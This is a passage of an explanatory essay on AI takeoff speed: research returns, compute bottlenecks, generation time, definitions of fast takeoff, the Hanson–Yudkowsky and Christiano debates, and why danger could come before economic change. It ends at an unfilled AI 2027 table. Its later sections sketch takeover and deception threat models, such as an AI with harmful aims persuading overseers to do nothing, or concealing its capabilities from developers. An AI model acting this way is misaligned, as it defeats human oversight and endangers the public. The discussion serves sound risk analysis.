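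The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the method gives a 90 percent probability that r is between 1.07 and 3.21. The corresponding ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data there are compatible with either acceleration or fading.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are poor. Counting the papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. For example, language models use a design feature called residual connections, which owes much to work in computer vision. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate.

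They also tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Computing spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency threefold. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight, which puts r just below 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

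Chan and colleagues see a bias in the other direction. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. The estimates also don't match the model, because they measure the computing power needed to *train* an AI system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the computing power needed to *run* one.

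Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. They average λ and β over the three fields, getting 1.40 and 1.01, and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. After about 17 months, the pace is ten times what it was, and a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. The result holds only if r stays at this level and nothing else slows progress.

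A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, although λ is meant to represent effort lost to duplication. If λ is instead 1 and β is smaller, so that r stays the same, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months, which is slower but still very fast.

The equation may be a bigger problem than the estimates. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones wrote it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, far from the case of a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could produce unlimited progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. It also lets AI systems become more numerous but not smarter, and unlimited copies of an early language model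 such as GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. Gains in intelligence might matter much more than extra copies, or they might come much more slowly than gains in efficiency.

### Computing power for experiments

The model above treats labour as the only input to research, but experiments also need chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 percent.

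Ho and Whitfill show how much limited computing power could slow self-improvement. Suppose research effort is L^(1−ε) · K^ε, where L is the number of AI researchers and K is the computing power for experiments. They put ε at about two-thirds, because computing power takes up roughly that share of research spending. If K is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 percent, and the returns that matter for an explosion fall from r to (1 − ε) · r. This divides every estimate by three, so the central estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and progress fades in all three fields.

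One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much as before, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and K effectively doubles along with L. The reply holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the savings disappear, because better software increases the effective size of those models by the same proportion.

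Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but other results do not carry over. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains when computing power is plentiful but fairly small ones when it is scarce.

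Another way to model the problem puts a ceiling on the acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a research note that Forethought published in 2025 and labelled as rough, uses a formula in which a number ρ measures how well labour can stand in for computing power. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can raise research effort. Suppose K and L both start at 1, ρ is −0.2, and the supply of AI labour becomes unlimited. The labour term drops to zero, and research effort rises to (½)^(−5), or 32 times its starting level. The note gives this ceiling as about thirty. At ρ = −0.5 the ceiling would be four, and at ρ = −1 it would be two.

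At a thirtyfold pace, a year of progress would take about twelve days, so a bottleneck of this kind could allow a very large acceleration before it took hold. A twofold limit would rule out anything most people would call an explosion. There is no good estimate of ρ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each discovers.

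Training runs need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model's capability is T times the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. Past progress seems to have depended on growing training runs, but that may be because researchers expected more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. With a fixed supply, they might have found other methods.

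### Data

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text for training language models is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People can write more examples for the models to learn from, but will struggle to do so for systems that are better than they are.

In mathematics and coding, developers partly get around this by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research also allows quick checks, but a result in biology may require weeks in a laboratory.

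AI systems might therefore keep getting better at AI research while improving much more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating a narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from a broad one, which matters for the economy. Only the narrow capability has to improve for the software loop to accelerate.

It is also unclear how much past software progress came from better data. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of it did, counting both better filtering of training text and the material that companies spend large sums on for later training. If he is right, an automated workforce would have to produce good data as well as clever algorithms. It seems possible to automate some of that work, since AI systems could help design the tasks their successors train on, but filtering seems to give a one-time gain.

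### Tasks that resist automation

A superhuman coder with poor research judgment speeds up some steps of research and leaves others at human speed. The parts of an AI system can also improve unevenly. If half of a system's computing power goes into a process that AI researchers cannot improve, improving the rest can at most double the system's efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while AI systems work through the parts of the work they are good at, then slows once the remaining parts dominate. They expect the largest early gains where checking a result takes few resources, as when engineers make an existing model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as with new network designs. Some of the easy parts also leave little room for improvement. For example, chip-level code that already runs at half its theoretical maximum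 speed can be made at most twice as fast.

Acceleration may continue beyond an initial spurt if AI systems learn to do the remaining tasks while the spurt lasts. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automation can in principle cause an explosion despite the bottlenecks these tasks create, provided it spreads fast enough in both software and hardware research. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate, or on how much they would slow the rest.

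### Long training runs and generation time

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, no matter how many AI researchers are waiting for the result. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through later stages of training, and more efficient methods let a new model reach a given level with less training. Chan and colleagues do not know how far either approach can go.

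Ord's analysis centres on this delay. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so any small rise in A immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, AI companies must finish an improvement before they can use it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the **generation time**. In the accelerating row of the worked example, A reaches infinity after 31 months. If each generation takes three months, only ten fit into that period, and each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity.

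He shows the difference with the rule that each generation adds A² to A. In the continuous version, A goes to infinity in a finite time. In the step-by-step version, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite after any number of steps.

Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves that a singularity requires two conditions:

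- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited period.
- The gains add up to infinity, so that A eventually passes every finite level.

Chalmers's machines, which arrive after two years, one year, six months and so on, meet the first condition. But making each generation shorter than the last is not enough. If the first takes a year, the second half a year and the *n*th 1/*n* years, the total time grows without limit, so no singularity occurs even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the total is finite, and a singularity occurs even if the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to A.

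A singularity therefore depends far more on shrinking the delay than on making large gains. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the delay can shrink to zero. New technology for printing chips takes decades to develop, and a better method of initial training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but these improvements probably run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

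In another course he considers plausible, A at first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Eventually A levels off because of the limits of chips, algorithms, training data or intelligence itself. This could happen well below the highest physically possible level of intelligence.

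A continuous model can also grow faster than exponentially without reaching a singularity, for example if dA/dt = A · log(A). Very few equations behave this way, which may explain why earlier modellers paid them little attention. When Ord takes the delay into account, this kind of growth becomes the normal case.

His result is a good reason to doubt a literal singularity, but it gives little reason to expect slow progress. He notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

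The result also makes an explosion harder to recognise from early data. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the simple growth equation would suggest a singularity ahead. Ord shows that this pattern, continued indefinitely, never produces one. Slow growth over a limited period does not rule one out either, because the conditions concern the whole future course of the loop. Even an infinite score on a capability measure might mean little. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. A system that never failed at the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite score but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

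### Whether today's feedback sustains itself

The calculation of a tenfold pace in 17 months assumes full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI already helps enough to cause a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress in AI capabilities speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

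returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability

For the first, they use a value of 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

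Nobody has measured the actual effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent together with a model that scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent per point when compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

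Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. They also note that faster engineers do not speed up research by the same factor, because labour is only one of research's inputs. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point.

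The threshold is just as uncertain. If the returns to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, slightly below the 9 percent that the engineers' reports imply. It would rise if research inputs have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. This is quite possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months.

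The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each additional point has probably been increasing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same calculation that the gains are still below the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data needed to improve AI further. In the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, these economic loops add to the software loop, and only the sum has to exceed 1. The software loop contributes about 0.6 on the figures above, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than about 0.4. There are no reliable estimates of whether they do. They are slower than the software loop and depend on construction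 that people can block. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's co-authors, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They were least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They reviewed the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

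## What counts as a fast takeoff

Whether such an acceleration would count as a fast takeoff depends on what "fast" describes. People who expect a fast takeoff may mean that it will start soon, that it will be over quickly, that AI will improve in sudden jumps, or that one project will leave everyone else behind. These claims are largely independent. Takeoff could start next year but last three decades. It could be over in a month without any sudden jump, if AI improved at a steady, very high rate. A dozen companies could go through such a short takeoff together if they copied each other's discoveries quickly enough.

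Forecasters don't agree on whether an early takeoff would also be a fast one. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulations in which AI automates coding early also tend to reach superintelligence sooner afterwards, because some of the same assumptions speed up both stages. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents the model, notes that one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, partly expects later takeoffs to be faster, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then.

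Clearer definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by staff, concludes that people with similar training still form very different views from the same data.

### Time, output and milestones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by elapsed time in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological change, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. A two-year takeoff would alarm most people, but it is moderate on this scale. Deciding when a takeoff begins and ends is harder, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria for this are generally ambiguous.

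In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on the growth of world economic output, which doesn't require anyone to identify human-level AI. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four-year period has to be complete by then because any one-year doubling also lies inside some longer period in which output doubles. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

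If output doubles in *n* years, it grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year on average:

| Time for output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3 percent, roughly the present rate |
| 8 years | 9 percent |
| 4 years | 19 percent |
| 2 years | 41 percent |
| 1 year | 100 percent |

A slow takeoff in this sense could still be very quick. Suppose growth is 3 percent in the first year and the rate then doubles annually, to 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192 percent. Output more than doubles from the second year through the fifth, before it first doubles within a single year. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from 3 percent to 96 percent in five years. Critics of the test also argue that AI could become dangerous before it measurably affects output.

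Other definitions measure the time between two levels of ability. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His estimate was about three years. Because this definition is based on what AI could do, slow adoption by businesses does not lengthen the takeoff.

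The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones:

- An **automated coder** can replace the entire coding staff of a company's AGI project.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** can do all the research on AI software, including the choice of experiments, and makes human researchers obsolete.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is further ahead of the project's best human researcher, by a factor of two, than that person is ahead of the median researcher.
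- A **top-human-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence** is further ahead of the best humans, again by a factor of two, than they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The project's main measure of takeoff is the time from the automated coder to superintelligence. Under this measure, takeoff begins earlier than under a definition that counts from human-level AI.

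### The AI Futures takeoff model

In this model, the speed of takeoff depends largely on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A superhuman coder may lack this skill. Better taste means learning more from each experiment, even when chips are scarce.

The fastest takeoffs usually happen when better taste is enough to make progress accelerate, without more chips or better coding. This requires taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find, which it does not do with the median values of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters. If only taste improved, each doubling of the factor by which AI speeds up research would take 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. Across all the simulations, outcomes range from a takeoff of months to a loop that fizzles out and needs more computing power before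 AI reaches superintelligence.

The model gives superintelligence a 26 percent chance of following the automated coder within one year and a 43 percent chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast of December 2025. He noted that the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and that companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments. More than a quarter of his 60 percent therefore comes from his judgment about things the model omits. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than better estimates of the inputs.

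### One path, several verdicts

Suppose AI can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks. Thirty months later, a company has an automated coder. Six months after that, AI can do every cognitive task as well as people, and four months later it is superintelligent.

Applying the economic test also requires a path for output, and the same AI systems could lead to very different paths. If regulation and habit slow adoption, output might grow by 5 percent a year for four years and then double in the fifth, once superintelligent systems run their own factories. If businesses adopt each system quickly, output might instead grow by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in the first four years before doubling in the fifth.

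| Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | 4 months | Moderate |
| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | 10 months | Within the one year to which Lifland gives 30 percent |
| Time from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks | 3 years | The definition sets no line between fast and slow |
| World output with slow adoption | Up 22 percent in four years, then doubles in one | Fast |
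| World output with quick adoption | Up 140 percent in four years, then doubles in one | Slow |

If adoption is quick, this takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test, even though superintelligence arrives ten months after the automated coder. If adoption is slow, it counts as fast, even though the AI systems are the same. The dates also don't show whether ability rose steadily or in jumps between the milestones, or whether the leading company had rivals a week behind it or none.

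### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that last possibility in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did, with many people contributing. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve itself far beyond everything else in anywhere from hours to a few years.

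Hanson started from tools that help make better tools. Such loops are common, and he called an especially productive one a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and he counted at most three in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its tools to itself and uses them to improve one another until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this.

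The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start in the most powerful technology of the century and a plan for self-improvement, but it displaced hardly anything before it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

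Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. A lead grows when earlier wins help secure later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need each other's products. The first farmers and industrialists gained less of a lead over their rivals than the earliest form of life did, which he attributed mainly to their information leaking more easily.

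Yudkowsky agreed with all these factors and added another, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. This is a good reply to the Engelbart analogy, since better software didn't change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, but it doesn't show that a single project would win. If progress still takes thousands of small insights, a company with automated researchers might find them all itself, or it might keep losing them to rivals through leaks. A company that kept its best system for its own research would at least leak less than one that sold it.

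Hanson expected the first human-level AI to consist of simulated human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain simulation. His argument about small insights doesn't depend on that prediction.

### Weaker versions first

Christiano took over the gradualist side with an argument that doesn't depend on brain simulations. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful system would still transform the world. Investors would also have reason to fund the weaker version, because if an investment would pay for AI that could take over the world, half that sum would have been worth spending six months earlier on AI that could merely transform it. Despite his gradualist reputation, Christiano still saw about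 a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 account of his dispute with Yudkowsky.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online discussion, Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they will have a comparable effect. A precursor can contain 95 percent of the technology and have less than 10 percent of the impact. When a technology has to cross a threshold before it works at all, steady improvement below the threshold achieves very little. He knew of no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower than their successful plane.

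Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between apes and people. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to people each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from the 2008 debate, he guesses that one improvement led to another in human ancestors, for instance when modelling other individuals made them better at modelling themselves.

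Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for doing science, so it could easily miss small changes that would have made them much better at developing technology. AI companies want useful systems and will adopt any easy change that makes their products much better, which leaves fewer large gains to discover by accident. Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, not for nuclear engineering, yet those brains were general enough to build a reactor. He concludes that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities.

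This shows that such a jump is possible, despite Christiano's reply. But it gives little idea of how likely AI companies are to encounter one, because the search for better AI is so different from natural selection.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky thinks the interval could be a month, and he objects that feedback loops don't respond smoothly to small changes. For example, a reactor that starts with 1,000 neutrons has practically none left after 10,000 generations if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, but about 22 million if each is 1.001 times the size.

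Growth past the threshold can still be slow, because its speed also depends on how long each generation takes. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. That many generations pass quickly in a reactor, but they would take about 173 years if each generation of AI took three months. AI has also been giving partial help with AI research for several years, which fits Christiano's expectation better than the idea of a mediocre stage lasting only a month. Yudkowsky could still say that these systems do not yet improve themselves in the sense he means.

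Unused computing power is another possible cause of a jump. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, notes that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and that progress could become very easy if only one last insight were missing. Yudkowsky adds that a human brain cannot become a hundred times larger overnight, but an AI system could run on a hundred times as many chips. The jump would have been most dramatic if a small laboratory had discovered general intelligence while most of the world's chips were being used for something else. Christiano expects fewer surprises once investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, because developers will already have filled the obvious gaps. Some spare capacity would remain even with heavy investment, because a company that has finished training a model can use the same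 chips to run many copies of it.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Both men cited past inventions, and there were enough of them for either to find support. AI Impacts tried to replace the anecdotes with measurements. The researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused sudden progress, chose measures for each, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and gathered historical data. They then extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of it each new record came. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, which counted as a discontinuity of 95 years.

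AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. It reports 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, which 63 separate events produced. Of these discontinuities, 39 were worth at least a century. Many came from sparse or irregular data, so the researchers also judged whether each was a clear departure from the earlier trend. Ten events produced a clear jump of a century or more:

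- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858
- its successor of 1866
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- nuclear weapons
- a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones

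Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained such a jump. This share is best read as a rough upper limit for technology in general, since AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that its researchers looked for cases likely to be discontinuous and chose them without a formal procedure.

The results don't clearly support either side. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, although Christiano has used ships as an example of gradual progress. That lead falls to between 11 and 13 years if researchers treat the earlier trend as already accelerating, so the size of a jump depends on which curve they extend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive, but not clearly ahead in destruction per dollar.

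Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a discontinuity of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, an important neural network for image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. This supports Christiano's view, but ten years is a coarse threshold for a field that changes so fast. A jump of four years would not count in the study, but it could eliminate all the time people had planned to spend preparing.

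Grace (2020) found in *Discontinuous progress in history* that discontinuities often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a relatively sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

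Grace also describes how gradual improvement can produce a jump. Aeroplanes were getting faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly the whole distance. By then it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Missiles produced another jump in 1957, since a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted that jump, because the speed a missile needs to reach another continent can be calculated from physics.

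### How much warning to expect

Language models have become steadily better at predicting text, but researchers have no formula for working out which level of accuracy would let a model design a weapon or take over a research programme. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that trend lines could stay smooth while the abilities people care about arrive suddenly. Christiano replies that he is willing to forecast gradual change in practical measures too, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and that Yudkowsky should propose better measures if he rejects these.

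If Christiano is right, the world will be visibly strange well before AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. People could test systems slightly below human level, learn from their failures and involve governments. Many companies and states would share control, which would create many chances to influence events but leave nobody clearly in charge.

Yudkowsky expects almost no public warning. In his main scenario, the economy grows by about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. The conventional view might still be that transformative AI is decades away, and researchers would need a working method of controlling it before they had a comparable system to practise on. He also doubts that people would respond sensibly to visible changes, citing the slow expansion of vaccine production during the Covid pandemic.

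In Yudkowsky's kind of takeoff, late recognition follows almost directly, because even attentive people would have little to notice. In Christiano's kind, the evidence would be available, and people would recognise the danger too late only if they ignored the evidence, disagreed about it or took too long to act.

Early observations give little evidence of which kind of takeoff is coming, because both men expect steady progress at first. When they looked for a prediction they disagreed on for the next few years, they settled on a bet about when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a question only loosely connected to the shape of a takeoff.

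Gradual progress can also leave too little time to respond. Suppose an AI system's ability triples every year, from 7 percent of the human level to 22 percent, then 66 percent, then about 200 percent. The rate is constant, but in the final year the system goes from clearly worse than people to about twice as good. A new law can take several years to pass and enforce. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions. In the example of a ten-month takeoff, an annual inspector who visited a month before the company had its automated coder would next return a month after it had superintelligence.

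## Why danger could arrive before visible economic change

Someone who checks on AI progress once a year could miss a takeoff that lasts ten months, and so could anyone who waits for it to show up in economic statistics. AI systems may become dangerous, and the point of no return may then pass, before the effects on daily life become obvious. The claim that people will recognise the danger too late rests partly on this order of events. If events do happen in this order, economic output and employment are **lagging indicators**, which change only after the danger has arrived.

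The argument has three premises:

1. AI companies use new systems themselves before they release them.
2. The rest of the economy takes years to adopt a new technology.
3. A few capabilities, in a small number of systems, are enough to cause a catastrophe.

If all three are true, output and employment could look normal until after the point of no return, depending on how long each delay lasts.

### Two capabilities and two delays

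Christiano's test dates AI progress by the growth of world output. Kokotajlo (2020) objected to this practice in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He thinks forecasters should care about the point of no return, which he expects to be a period of shrinking human influence rather than a single day. It could come when a company deploys a dangerous system, when the system finishes training, or years earlier if less advanced AI has already changed events for the worse.

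Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI, but different capabilities might cause them, and each effect would take time to appear. Suppose AI that can do most office and factory work exists in year 2, but businesses need five years to install it, so growth accelerates in year 7. AI that can manipulate a government doesn't exist until year 4, but it needs only one year to do its damage, so the point of no return comes in year 5, two years before growth accelerates. If businesses could install the same AI in two years, growth would accelerate in year 4, a year before the point of no return.

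Kokotajlo concludes that economic output is only "tenuously and noisily" connected to the danger. Anyone who expects the danger and the economic change to arrive together has to show that the capabilities behind them are closely related and take a similar time to have their effects. He doesn't claim that the danger must come first, though in a later comment he said it probably would.

He defines acceleration as growth clearly faster than today's, for instance 9 percent a year or more. His argument therefore allows for a lot of visible change beforehand, such as very profitable AI products and upheaval in some occupations. In one of his scenarios, everyone is alarmed about AI when the point of no return arrives, because weaker systems have made so much money and caused smaller accidents. Yet world output has not accelerated, because the new technology takes years to spread. Slow-moving statistics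 alone are not enough evidence that people will recognise the danger late.

### Why a few capabilities might be enough

One of Kokotajlo's arguments is that new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth the price to a political faction that uses it as a strategist, but it would be too expensive to replace an accountant, because automating a job saves money only if the machine costs less than the worker. Accelerating the whole economy requires automating many jobs, so it may not happen until prices fall.

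The argument also holds that wars and political struggles can be quicker than economic change. To accelerate growth, companies have to design and test new products and robots, build factories and compete with established firms. The Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés started with a small force and conquered Mexico in two years. Regulation could delay economic change further by holding back civilian uses of AI until the systems are powerful enough to get around the rules.

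Causing destruction may also be easier than speeding up economic growth. Kokotajlo estimated in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could noticeably accelerate the world economy.

An AI system with harmful aims could gain time without attacking anyone, by persuading the people in charge to do nothing. If its developers' safety method had failed, the system would only have to support the respected experts who already thought the method had worked. People could do similar damage with AI that has no aims of its own. A company that dismissed the risks could use its latest system to win the argument with regulators, or tools for mass persuasion could damage public debate so badly that society could no longer deal with the risks from AI. In a cold war over AI, governments might also keep the best systems for themselves, which would prevent growth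 that was technically possible.

Kokotajlo argues that with so many possible routes, at least one is likely to lead to disaster before growth accelerates. The number of routes is weak evidence, because someone could write an equally long list of ways for growth to come first. AI might do the world's bookkeeping, write its software and design its drugs long before any system could manipulate a government. The points about cost and delay are stronger, since they apply to many dangerous uses.

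Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Yet world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity, and its growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader replied with estimates in which annual population growth had already doubled by 1700, from 0.09 to 0.18 percent. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought most of his points would still hold.

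The conquest of Mexico is evidence against using economic output to measure danger. It is weaker evidence that people notice danger too late, because the inhabitants could see that an army had arrived.

### What insiders know and outsiders don't

A company that builds an AI system is also its first user. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, it enters products and workflows, and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. They note that an acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories while the wider economy is still at an earlier stage. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both using their own coding models heavily.

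As AI research speeds up, the same delay before release leaves outsiders further behind. If a company uses its systems for six months before releasing them, and research is moving at ten times the ordinary pace, outsiders miss what would ordinarily be five years of progress. A system might also conceal what it can do, in which case even its developers would underestimate it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how such a gap might develop. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. The speeds below are for OpenBrain's research on algorithms, relative to the same research without AI.

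| Month | Inside OpenBrain | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
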